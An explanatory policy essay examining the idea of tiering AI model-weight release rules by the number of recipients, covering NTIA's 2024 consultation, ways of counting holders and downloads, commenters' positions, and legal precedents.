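# Staged Release of AI Model Weights by Number of Recipients

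## Model weights, and the proposal to count who holds them

Staged release by number of recipients is a proposal to set the rules for releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) model's weights according to how many parties the developer gives them to. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a trained model responds. A developer might face few duties when it gives the weights to a dozen laboratories, more once 10,000 organisations have them, and the most when it posts them for anyone to download. The idea entered US federal policy in February 2024 as part of one question in a public consultation, but federal policy has since taken a different approach. The proposal keeps some appeal because developers usually either keep weights private or publish them, and nobody can recall published weights.

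### What a copy of the weights gives its holder

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The output depends on a long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on many examples. The models that most worry policymakers have at least tens of billions of weights. In a common storage format that uses two bytes per number, ten billion weights take up about 20 gigabytes, so the product of a costly training run can fit on a memory stick. Running the model also requires code and suitable chips, but not the training data, which the developer can publish or withhold separately.

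Most people who use AI never hold a model's weights. They reach the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, while the weights stay on servers the developer controls. Someone who gets outputs this way uses the model without holding its weights, and the developer can watch for misuse, refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes an extreme case. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide, which it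 could not have done if those customers had held the weights.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, lists three things that change when a developer releases a model's weights. The list is in NTIA's *AI Model Weights*, part of the background chapter of a report to the president.

Recipients can alter the model. The main method is fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, such as text in a language that the original training covered poorly. Other methods need no new data. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, pruning removes some of them, and merging combines several models into one. All of this takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch, and NTIA expects the gap to widen. (One forecast it cites is that leading models will need 1,000 times the computing power of GPT-4, OpenAI's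 2023 model, by the late 2020s or early 2030s.) The relative ease of altering a model also helps people who want to remove its safeguards and pass the result on. Users can sometimes bypass a closed model's safeguards too, with carefully built prompts, and some developers offer fine-tuning through an API. NTIA still judges that open models have significantly fewer safeguards built into them.

The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model, moderate its use, or revoke access. It can ask a distribution platform such as Hugging Face, where developers post models for download, to remove the files, but anyone who already has them can share them by other routes, such as BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central point at which anyone could stop the copying. The French company Mistral AI first released its model Mixtral 8x7B this way.

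Finally, the model runs on machines the recipient owns or rents. A hospital or a bank can then use it without sending confidential data to the developer, which is a large part of the appeal. But this also means nobody else sees misuse as it happens. Very large or heavily used models are a partial exception, because they tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be asked to take them down.

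All three of these consequences begin with the first recipient, although NTIA presents them as consequences of making weights *widely* available. A single hospital that receives the weights can fine-tune them on its own hardware, out of the developer's sight. A contract may forbid this, and one hospital is easier to sue than a million strangers, but the hospital still has the technical ability. The number of recipients changes only how many parties have these powers, so any case for a numerical threshold has to rest on how many parties have them.

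### Forms of release

Developers have several options between secrecy and publication. In order of increasing access:

| Form of release | Who has the weights | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal only | The developer | Everything |
| API | The developer; outsiders get outputs | Monitor use, refuse requests, withdraw the model |
| Limited release | The developer and recipients it has chosen | Pick the recipients and bind them by contract |
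| Gated release | Anyone whose download request a person or an automatic check approves | Screen applicants and keep a list of them |
| Open release | Anyone who downloads the files | Attach a licence |

The field calls a model open-weight when its developer has chosen the last of these. The biggest step in the table is from API to limited release, because that is when a copy first leaves the developer's custody. For the purposes of a threshold, a recipient is a party to whom the developer deliberately gives a copy, so a model behind an API has no recipients, even if it has millions of users. A licence gives the developer less control than keeping the file does. Some licences forbid certain uses or redistribution, but NTIA notes that they can be hard to enforce.

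In a staged release, the developer moves down the table, or adds recipients within one row, in steps with time between them. The pause gives researchers a chance to study the model and allows problems at one stage to appear before the next begins. How long a pause should be is unclear. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, whom NTIA quotes, says substantial research into a model's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

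### Question 1(c)

The proposal to attach a number to these steps began with a problem of definition. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Section 4.6 directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NTIA, to consult the public and report on "dual-use foundation models" whose weights are "widely available". The order defined the first phrase to mean a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters, applies across many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating powerful cyberattacks. A model qualified even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

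The order did not define "widely available." In its February 2024 request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA described openness and wide availability as terms without clear definition or consensus. In Question 1(c), it asked, "Should 'wide availability' of model weights be defined by level of distribution?" If so, NTIA wanted to know at what level it should presume weights to be widely available, and it gave three examples: 10,000 entities, 1 million entities, and open publication. If not, it asked for another definition.

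That is all of the official text, and it is less detailed than later talk of "thresholds" might suggest. NTIA proposed no rule. The text around the question does not explain why it uses 10,000 or 1 million, figures a hundredfold apart, or what an "entity" is. Open publication differs from the other two examples because it describes a manner of distribution and implies no number of recipients. A file on a public website is open even if only a dozen people ever download it. The question also concerned a single line, between models that fall within the scope of a report and models that do not. Turning that into a scheme of tiers would require attaching duties to the line, so that releases below it are exempt, and then drawing more lines.

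In other parts of the same question, NTIA asked how long open models take to match closed ones, and whether some forms of access, such as an API or local hosting, carry more risk than others. The time lag and the form of access are both alternatives to the number of recipients for deciding when a release deserves attention.

### From consultation to exemption

NTIA received 332 written comments and published its conclusions in July 2024 in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It deliberately left open whether to restrict open weights, finding too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It therefore advised the government to monitor open models by collecting evidence through research, standards and possibly compulsory audits, and by evaluating that evidence, partly by tracking how long capabilities take to appear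 in open models after they appear in closed ones. It also advised the government to be ready to act, with limits on access among the possible measures.

The glossary in NTIA's report defines a model as open when its developer has released the weights openly to the public, by download or other means, and gives no number of recipients. On a natural reading of this definition, a limited release to 10,000 chosen recipients would not be open. The report recommends that the government develop "thresholds", but as part of a toolkit for tracking risks, alongside indicators and risk portfolios.

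President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the occasion for defining "widely available". His administration has since favoured open weights because they give start-ups a cheaper alternative to the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic. A White House official told Reuters on 24 November 2026 that "strong support" for open weights was the administration's clear and long-standing policy, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

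The most concrete result so far is an exemption for US open-weight models. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that allows the government access to certain AI models in the 30 days before their release, and on 4 August the White House showed leading companies its framework for testing them. According to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) ("White House AI review excludes US open-weight models"), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that relays US press accounts, developers are to voluntarily submit closed US models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and cyberattack. US open-weight models are excluded, although a leap in capability could bring one under review later. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the same exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The White House does not intend to publish the framework, so the details come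 from unnamed sources.

The August framework does the opposite of a recipient threshold, which would increase scrutiny as copies spread. Under the framework, a model whose weights never leave the company may go to the government for testing, while a model that anyone can download does not.

Official enthusiasm for open-weight AI is limited, mostly because of China. Stan (2026) points out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House left open-weight AI off its list of 15 technologies critical to national security. Chinese open-weight models have won American business customers because they are cheaper. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story carried by Hindustan Times in November 2026, describes a plan to make US companies disclose publicly when they use such models, though officials had stopped short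 of restricting the Chinese developers. Two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, want to go further and bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models.

Congress has worked on several AI bills but finished few. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) covers a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Global Times' *GT Voice*, a hostile editorial in Chinese state media, identifies it as the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans. A more demanding bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would require developers of the most capable models to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports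 that it sets these duties according to a system's capabilities. The bill's future is uncertain. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and may proceed without her Republican partner.

Industry is split along commercial lines. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, organised a letter against "premature restrictions" on open models, which create customers for his chips. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which earns its money from closed models, replied that sufficiently capable open models could help people develop biological weapons. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open weights as recently as 2 December (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to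 open-weight AI models*). The criteria under discussion are whether the weights are public, how capable the model is, and which country it comes from. None of these measures, as reported, depends on the number of recipients.

### The argument for counting recipients

NTIA asked about numerical thresholds without arguing for them, so a defender of thresholds has to supply the argument. The best starting point is a problem NTIA described in 2024. Evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model's weights may appear only after a model with those capabilities exists or has already been released, and by then it may be too late for that model. A small release seems to offer a way around this problem. A limited number of parties would hold the weights at first, and the release would then be widened or stopped depending on what happened. Three things have to be true for this plan to work.

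1. **Risk grows with the number of recipients.** Each additional copy has to add some chance of misuse or of onward copying. If nearly all the danger came with the first hundred copies, or none of it before open publication, a line at 10,000 would mark nothing.
2. **Developers can count recipients and keep them to that number.** A tier of 10,000 exists only while the weights stay with those 10,000. One recipient who posts the file online has turned the tier into an open release, whatever the rules say.
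3. **What people learn in a small tier carries over to a larger one.** A quiet year among chosen recipients has to be evidence about what a much larger and less selected group would do with the same weights.

These assumptions can fail separately. If the weights leak, the scheme breaks down even though risk does rise with the number of recipients. Even if a tier never leaks, its results could be misleading about wider release if its members were chosen for being trustworthy.

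## What a recipient threshold counts

A rule that takes effect at 10,000 recipients has to define what counts as a recipient. NTIA used the term "entities", and the total for a single release can vary widely depending on whether a regulator counts the organisations that received the file, the people who can access it, or the number of times a server sent it.

### Five counts for one model

A regulator could count recipients, users, holders, copies or downloads. The developer deliberately gives recipients the weights, while users may only ever see the outputs. A holder is any party with a usable copy, whether or not the developer approved. A copy is one stored instance of the file, so a hospital that keeps the model on a server and a backup disk is one holder with two copies. A download is one transfer of the file from a server, although platforms use the word more loosely.

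Suppose a developer gives a language model to a university laboratory, a bank and a cloud company. The laboratory downloads the file once and keeps it on a server, a backup disk and a student's laptop. Ten researchers use it. The student then hands a copy on a memory stick to a friend at a start-up, without asking anyone. The bank's software fetches the model afresh every night for 30 nights, overwriting the previous night's file, and 2,000 employees put questions to it. The cloud company downloads it once, installs it on 50 servers and rents access to a million customers. Leaving out the developer itself, the counts are:

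| Party | Recipients | Holders | Downloads | Copies | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Friend at the start-up | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bank | 1 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Cloud company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 1,000,000 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 32 | 55 | 1,002,011 |

The most worrying event here is the student's gift, which adds one holder and one copy but no downloads. The bank accounts for 30 of the 32 downloads but keeps only one copy. The developer would know its three recipients from its contracts and could count the downloads from a server log. It would learn about the 55 copies only if the recipients reported them, and it would probably never learn about the fourth holder.

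### Why downloads are a poor substitute

The download figure that Hugging Face publishes for every model it hosts measures requests to a server, though its availability makes downloads a tempting unit. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the platform counts every request for certain marker files, including requests in which a program asks about the file without fetching it. The default marker is a short settings file that contains no weights. For datasets, by contrast, Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* describes counting everything that one internet address fetches within five minutes as a single download.

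The resulting count can be too low or too high. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, a survey of how widely people use open language models, point out that a large deployment can register as one download if the company downloads the model once and then uses its own copy. Bots and automated software tests repeatedly download the same small models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automated tests keep downloading OPT-125M, a model hardly anyone uses.

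Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* describes a snapshot from 9 July 2026 in which one small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 255.4 million downloads. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users in 2025. The comparison is rough because people can download open models without an account, but 255 million is clearly not the number of parties with a copy.

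There are better counts than the public download total. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, used internal records to count at most one download per user per day. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes detailed logs that publishers can buy. Each entry carries a scrambled identifier for the account, or for the internet address if the person had not logged in, so a publisher can estimate how many distinct downloaders it had. The estimate is imprecise because a whole office may share one address and one person may use several. The public total may also be unstable. *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a post on Hugging Face's forum by a user who records the figures daily, reports that the all-time count for some models fell overnight. A developer could therefore cross a threshold one day and be back under it the next.

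Lambert and Brand still defend using downloads to compare models, because their other usage data show the same trends. That seems right for their purpose. You can establish that one family of models is more popular than another without knowing how many parties hold either, but you need that number to apply a legal threshold.

### Hard cases

Counting recipients excludes bots and repeat downloads, but someone still has to decide what counts as one recipient. That decision affects the two main risks, leaks and misuse, differently. A leak requires someone who can copy the file out, while misuse requires someone who can run the model and sometimes also someone who can alter it.

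A company with 50,000 employees that signs one contract is, as a legal entity, one recipient and one holder. Its chance of leaking the weights depends on how many employees can copy the file, which might be six engineers or everyone with access to a shared drive. The chance of misuse depends on how many can query the model. A regulator would see one contract and would have to ask the company for both numbers, which the company may not know. For example, one Hugging Face tool for organisations shows administrators how much data each member downloaded, but not which models.

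A platform might not count the company as one party. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that when a developer makes people request access to a model, approval always goes to individual users and never to whole organisations. If 200 of the company's engineers apply, the developer's list shows 200 names. Hugging Face also lets organisations create accounts that are used for automated work and don't belong to any particular person.

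NTIA's two figures, 10,000 and 1 million, could describe the same release if the first is a number of organisations and the second a number of people. If 10,000 organisations each give 100 employees access to the file, a million people can copy it.

By contrast, a cloud host may hold one copy of the weights and serve a million customers. The customers never receive the weights and so can't leak them, which means the leak risk comes from the host's own staff and security. The risk of misuse depends on the number of customers, although the host can watch for misuse and close accounts. A regulator could easily identify the host and get customer numbers from its records. In its reply to Question 1(c), Hugging Face argued that APIs can make a model available even to malicious actors, and that a controlled model can pose greater risks than an open one because of the scale at which it is deployed.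 This is a fair objection to treating the host like a small laboratory, but it supports rules for the service rather than a cap on recipients, which wouldn't limit the number of customers.

Weights that ship encrypted inside a device are harder to classify. Hugging Face treats edge deployment (running a model on the device itself) as a type of local hosting, but NTIA's request for comment listed the two separately. If a manufacturer sells a million phones containing the same model, with the key locked in a chip so that owners can ask questions but can't read the weights, there are a million copies and a million users. The owners aren't holders in the relevant sense, because they can't fine-tune the weights or pass them on in usable form. But an owner who breaks the lock gets the weights used in every phone and can post them online.

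The leak risk therefore depends on how strong the lock is and how many capable people try to break it. The risk of misuse through ordinary questions rises with the number of users, and nobody monitors what they ask. A regulator could get sales figures easily but would need technical tests to judge the lock. It would be safer to count every buyer as a recipient unless the manufacturer can show that the lock withstands serious attack. If the regulator instead treated buyers as users until the lock failed, a million people would already have the phones by then.

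Suppose a bank wants to share the weights with 12 subsidiaries and an outside contractor. If a whole corporate group counts as one recipient, it can copy the weights to dozens of separately run computer systems without raising the count. If every legal entity counts, subsidiaries that exist only on paper inflate the count. The risk of a leak depends on the number of systems that store the weights and the people who administer them, while the risk of misuse depends on the staff who can query the model, including the contractor's. Company registers show a regulator who owns whom but not where the weights are stored, so the bank would have to report each onward transfer. The developer's contract would also need to cover outsourcing, because on a strict definition the contractor's copy is a leak if only the bank approved it.

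Finally, suppose a developer puts the file at a public web address and tells a dozen colleagues, who all download it. There are 12 recipients and 12 holders, and for now misuse depends on those 12. But anyone else who found the address could also download the file, so there is no access restriction for a leak to break. This is a very small release by recipient count, yet NTIA's request gave "being publicly posted online" as an instance of wide availability. A regulator that knew the file existed could ask for the server log, which would show the 12 downloads.

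### Discovery

GitHub (2024), a platform where programmers share code, argued in its reply to NTIA that anything posted on the public internet is obscure by default, and that weights become widely available only when people discover them through platforms, links and social media. NTIA quoted this in a footnote to its report to caution that not every model gets the attention Mixtral did when Mistral AI released it over BitTorrent.

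The download figures, though imperfect, support GitHub's point. Longpre and colleagues examined 1.88 million models on Hugging Face. About 851,000 of them had at least 200 downloads, and these accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. Almost half of all downloads came from 2,875 models, each among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. More recent figures from theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm, are more lopsided, with 85.6% of models having fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Open publication alone is therefore a poor indicator of how many parties hold a model.

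GitHub doubted that any single number could define wide availability. It suggested looking at how many software projects depend on a model, how much people discuss and link to it, and whether popular applications include it. A regulator who tried this would have to choose between measures that disagree. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular on Hugging Face, found a rank correlation of 0.36 between a model's downloads and its "likes" (1 would mean identical rankings). TheCUBE Research found only one model that was among both the 25 with the most downloads in 2026 and the 25 with the most likes.

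For the models that concern governments, discovery probably matters less than GitHub implied. A leading developer's newest model would attract attention within hours, unlike the typical neglected file. A single post can also make an obscure file widely known, so the number of people who have found a file is a reasonable estimate of how many hold it now but a bad guide to how many will hold it next month. In the same comment, GitHub warned against "security through obscurity" as a defence against malicious use.

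### Who the recipients are, and what they can run

Hugging Face had a different complaint about thresholds, telling NTIA that "widely available" should take account of both how many parties have access (scale) and how diverse they are (breadth). A release to 500 software firms in one city would have more scale but less breadth than a release to 50 recipients drawn from hospitals, universities, security companies and civil-society groups.

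Hugging Face, whose business depends on people sharing models, was mainly interested in how a broader range of recipients could improve safety. It wants access for the people best placed to spot a model's risks, particularly outside organisations with no financial stake in the developer. A developer can arrange this without a large release, for example by having an independent body approve specific research projects. A more varied group could also add risk, since it will probably include some recipients with weaker security. A threshold of 50 recipients doesn't take any of this into account, and would put 50 independent auditors in the same tier as 50 of the developer's best customers.

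Hugging Face also distinguished availability from accessibility. Weights are available to anyone who can get the file, but accessible only to those with the computing power and skill to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated the cost of the specialised chips needed to run two large open-weight models on your own hardware. At early 2025 prices, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B required at least $200,000 worth and DeepSeek v3 required $256,000 worth, not counting servers. Renting chips was often easier, and smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger reasoning model could run on a personal computer.

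Perhaps only a few dozen of a thousand recipients could run a very large model on their own machines. This reduces the immediate risk of misuse but does little to prevent leaks, because a recipient without suitable chips can still send the file to somebody who has them. More recipients will probably be able to run the model as hardware improves and people find ways to compress it, and they will already have their copies by then. If a regulator allowed a large tier because most of its members lacked the hardware, the tier could become riskier even if no recipients were added.

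### The unit a threshold would have to name

A workable threshold would have to count recipients, since they are the closest thing to holders that a developer can list and a regulator can audit. Counting holders would be ideal for anyone worried about copies, because it would include people who got the weights through a leak, but those people have every reason to stay hidden. The threshold would also need a more careful definition than "entities". A reasonable one would count every individual or separately managed organisation that has ever received a usable copy from the developer or with its permission. This would include the bank's contractor and the bank's working subsidiaries, but not the subsidiaries that exist only on paper.

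The word "ever" is needed because a list of approved users can shrink while the number of holders stays the same. On Hugging Face, a publisher can withdraw someone's approval at any time, which blocks further access to the model's page but doesn't delete files they have already downloaded. The count should include people only once they receive the file, because a list of approved users may also include people who have never downloaded the model. For example, Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* describes a feature in which one approval covers every model in a group, including models the publisher adds later.

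The definition also needs an exception that puts any file people can fetch without approval in the open tier, however few have found it. (Whether a gate that automatically approves every applicant belongs there too is a harder question.)

Even with these repairs, the threshold would count a two-person laboratory the same as a cloud company with a million customers. A regulator could reduce the problem by making each recipient report how many people can copy the file, which affects the risk of a leak, and how many can query the model, which affects the risk of misuse. Neither these figures nor the recipient count would include parties who got the weights without permission, so after a leak the count could stay at three while thousands of people hold the weights.

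## Whether a number can mark a release as public

Once a regulator has settled how to count recipients, it still has to decide whether to use the count to classify a release as public. It could treat a release as public once it reaches a set number of recipients. Or it could ignore the number and consider the conditions of the release, such as whether a stranger can download the file or whether recipients may pass it on.

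### What each kind of rule does well

A numerical threshold is predictable. A developer that plans to give its weights to 3,000 universities knows in advance that it will stay under a threshold of 10,000. A regulator can check the developer's list of recipients against its contracts, which leaves little to argue about, whereas lawyers can spend years on whether a developer's vetting was "reasonable". Small developers, who can't afford those lawyers, probably gain the most. Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024), in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, an advocacy group's reply to NTIA, asked for AI rules that are "understandable and predictable" so that more people would take part in developing the technology. Their reasoning supports a count of recipients, though they did not ask for one.

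The trouble is that a developer can also plan around a number, by stopping at 9,999. That would be fine if the number tracked whatever the regulator was worried about. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024) offers a good way to check. It splits any threshold into four parts:

- the construct, which is the thing the regulator cares about
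- the metric, which is the quantity that stands in for it
- the value at which something happens
- the action that follows

The computing power threshold in Executive Order 14110 fits this scheme. The metric was the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, the value was 10^26, and the action was a duty to report to the government. Question 1(c) has a metric (the number of entities) and two possible values, but no construct and no action. The number of entities could stand in for either the risk of a leak or the risk of misuse, and these two risks can differ greatly even within one company.

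The Working Group also thinks any single metric is inadequate. Its example is Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator that took much less computing power to train than many prominent language models but carries its own risks. A count of recipients has a similar flaw, because it doesn't distinguish a mediocre chatbot from a model that can design viruses. However, NTIA's question covered only models that already met the executive order's definition of dual use, so a test of capability would have come before the count. The Working Group does not object to staged release. It favours small delays and testing in proportion to the risk, and it wants policymakers to consider who gets access as well as what they get.

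A regulator can use a test of conditions to check directly whether the developer still controls who receives the file. The vagueness that critics usually object to in such tests depends on the condition. A regulator can find out whether anyone can download a model by trying to download it. Deciding whether a developer vetted its recipients properly takes much more judgement, so a number has an advantage over that kind of condition.

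### How commenters answered the question

The Center for Data Innovation's 2024 reply to NTIA gives the fullest alternative to a number. The Center, a think tank that opposes restrictions on open models, wanted "widely available" to mean freely accessible on the internet. It told NTIA not to count downloads or the entities "making the model or model weights available for download". The quoted phrase describes the sites that offer a file, but NTIA more likely meant the parties that receive it. The Center's objection holds under either reading, because it wanted the definition to depend on whether people can find and get the file, regardless of how many have done so.

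The Center took this approach from US tax law. American charities must normally give a copy of their tax return to anyone who asks, unless they have made the return "widely available". As the Center summarises the regulation, the charity must announce that the document is available, explain how to download it, and use a format that allows an exact reproduction of the original. Anyone must be able to get the document without paying a fee or needing special hardware or software. The rule sets no minimum readership, so a return that nobody has ever opened can still be widely available. This makes sense for charities, since the purpose is to give the public the chance to look.

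The charity test works less well for model weights. A charity wants to pass because it then doesn't have to answer requests, but a developer whose duties began once its weights were widely available would want to fail. Each condition gives the developer a way to do so, such as charging a dollar for the download or posting a BitTorrent link with no instructions. The Center asked NTIA only for "similar definitions", and its own examples are simpler. A model would count as widely available as soon as the developer put it on its website or in a public repository such as GitHub or Hugging Face. That version is harder to avoid, though a regulator would still need to say that a token fee makes no difference.

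In its reply to NTIA, the Center also says it would treat a gated model as widely available if the developer has set the platform to approve requests automatically. This implies that it would not treat a model as widely available if the developer reviews requests and grants only some of them.

This seems right. A gate that approves everyone produces a list of names, which could be useful if the developer later needs to warn people about a flaw, but it doesn't keep the file from anyone. But the distinction between human and automated review is a little too neat. An employee who approves every request without reading it provides no more protection than a script does, while an automatic check might reject applicants from certain countries or those without a verified university account. A better test would be whether the gate turns away people the developer has reason to refuse. A regulator could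 check this by requesting the refusal rate or submitting a few applications under implausible names.

Chilson and Whitehair (2024) argued in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)* that NTIA did not need to draw a line between "open" and "closed" models. They wrote for the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technology. They expected dozens if not hundreds of variations in openness, so any line would usually be arbitrary. They were willing to call a model open if its developer had posted the weights in at least one freely accessible repository, as long as the label had little legal effect. In their view, the risk comes mainly from what people do with a model, so the law should punish concrete harms after they happen, whether the model was open or closed.

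The Center for Data Innovation makes a similar argument using cars. The bank robber John Dillinger used them for getaways, and the government responded by changing how it fought crime rather than banning cars.

This argument is persuasive for fraud or harassment, where there is a victim to complain and a court can order compensation. It is much weaker for the harms that made the executive order single out dual-use models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) points out that monitoring is not feasible when people can run a model on their own machines. The authorities would then often learn of a misuse only from its effects, and prosecuting somebody after a pandemic has started does very little good. Use and distribution are also not really separate, because what people can do with a model depends partly on whether they have the weights.

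Chilson and Whitehair argue that model weights are speech under the First Amendment, as a court held for source code during the encryption dispute of the 1990s, and that people who publish weights therefore have a protected interest in doing so. If courts accepted this, the government would have to justify restrictions on publishing weights to 50 people as well as to 50 million.

Several other commenters wanted to replace the number with a broader assessment. SIIA's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024), from a trade association of about 375 software and information companies, quotes Question 1(c) and recommends judging specific models by their risks, benefits and governance, with the degree and kind of openness as one factor. SIIA objects to sorting models in advance by fixed characteristics, such as the computing power used in training. It does not object to limited release, and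 elsewhere lists limits on who can access the weights as a way to reduce risk. Without fixed characteristics, however, developers would have to wait for someone's assessment to know how their models would be treated.

Hugging Face answered the same question by listing the ways weights are shared: directly between individuals, through platforms with or without access controls, and over file-sharing networks. It added that subsidised cloud computing can greatly increase the number of people able to use the weights. New America's Open Technology Institute (2024) saw no decisive definition of open or closed and wanted NTIA to focus on marginal risk, the risk that a more open release adds. Microsoft (2024) asked for clear and consistent definitions of open-source models and of the methods for distributing them.

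The organisations most worried about open weights have been no keener than others to set a numerical threshold. MIRI comes closest to giving a reason for one. It argues that weights are more secure when fewer places store them, because each additional party with legitimate access could share the file and is another target for thieves. But MIRI does not propose a threshold. It mainly proposes that developers release weights only when they can be confident that doing so will not cause significant harm.

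The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would choose recipients by need. It says that vaccine developers and cell biologists may have good reasons to use biological models with dangerous capabilities, but that this does not justify unlimited access for everyone else. The number of recipients would then equal the number of people with a good enough reason. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommends preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The effect of this recommendation would depend heavily on what "widely available" means, but the comment's summary of recommendations does not define it.

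None of these organisations proposed a number in answer to Question 1(c), or endorsed either of NTIA's. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises 31 replies in a paragraph each, including those from Meta, Google and IBM, and none of the summaries mentions a number of recipients. This is weak evidence about the whole consultation, because the Initiative campaigns for open-source software and chose replies it found compelling. The Future Society, whose reply is among the 31, did ask for thresholds, but wanted them based on the results of testing the model. With 332 replies, somebody may well have supported a figure such as 10,000, but the idea does not seem to have been popular.

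### What NTIA settled on

NTIA's definition is close to the Center for Data Innovation's position because it depends on whether the developer has released the weights openly to the public. Neither the executive summary nor the glossary of NTIA's final report explains why the definition doesn't include a number.

The report's background chapter doesn't explain this either, but it suggests a reason. It describes giving weights to vetted researchers but not to the general public as one form of structured access, in which different people get different levels of access at different times. If the important distinction is between chosen researchers and the public, the definition doesn't depend on whether there are 20 researchers or 20,000.

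Timing is another possible reason. NTIA recommended that the government set criteria for which dual-use models should undergo testing before developers make their weights widely available. A developer therefore has to know beforehand whether its release will count as wide. It knows whether it is about to post the weights publicly, but it can't know how many people will download them. A release might pass a threshold of 10,000 downloads a day later, when nobody could recall the copies. This is a strong objection to using numbers for open releases, but a weaker one for limited releases, because the developer decides how many recipients there will be.

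NTIA's phrase "openly to the public" leaves unclear whether a developer has released a model to the public if it gives copies to a roomful of strangers, or if it signs contracts with every university in the country. Lawmakers in other fields have dealt with similar cases for much longer.

### Counts and conditions in other rules

The closest precedent is in American securities law. A company that offers shares to the public must first register the offering and disclose information about its business, while a private offering is exempt. In *SEC v. Ralston Purina* (1953), the Supreme Court considered an animal-feed company that had sold unregistered shares to hundreds of its employees. The company said the offering was private because it was meant for key employees, though the buyers included a stenographer, an electrician and a bakeshop foreman. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)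 argued that an offer to a substantial number of people could not be private.

The Court rejected both arguments. It held that an offering is private if the people offered shares can "fend for themselves", and the company had not shown that its employees had the sort of information registration would have given them. A public offering could be made to few people or many, so the Court found no basis for reading a numerical limit into the statute. The number of people offered shares was at most a sign that some of them probably needed protection. But the Court added that the SEC was free to use a numerical test in deciding which claims of exemption to investigate. It would be sensible to use a recipient threshold for model weights in the same way. A release to 10,000 parties could trigger an inspection without being classified as public because of the number alone.

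The SEC later adopted a numerical limit anyway, but it applies only to some buyers. Under Rule 506(b), a company can sell unregistered shares to any number of accredited investors, who are mostly institutions and wealthy or professionally qualified people, but to no more than 35 others. The number of other buyers is a proxy for how many people may need the law's protection. A similar rule for model weights would strictly limit the number of unvetted recipients and limit vetted ones loosely or not at all.

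The comparison has limits, because securities law protects the recipients, while a rule on weights protects everyone else from them. An investor's expertise is reassuring, but expertise in someone who receives a model that can help make biological weapons is reassuring only if you also trust that person.

The US Export Administration Regulations set no number of recipients at which a release becomes public. They treat technology or software as "published" when it is available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination, however small the audience. Posting it on a public website qualifies, as does unlimited distribution at a conference that is generally open to interested people.

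Material that counts as "published" generally falls outside export controls, which is the opposite of what supporters of a recipient threshold want. A company may therefore need a licence to send a file privately to one foreign laboratory but not to post the same file for the whole world. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security notes a similar gap in the software controls of the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate export rules to hinder biological weapons programmes. Those controls do not apply to software "in the public domain". The Center thinks the Commerce Department could conceivably use its powers to stop a developer from publishing dangerous weights, but describes past uses of export controls against publication as rare and controversial.

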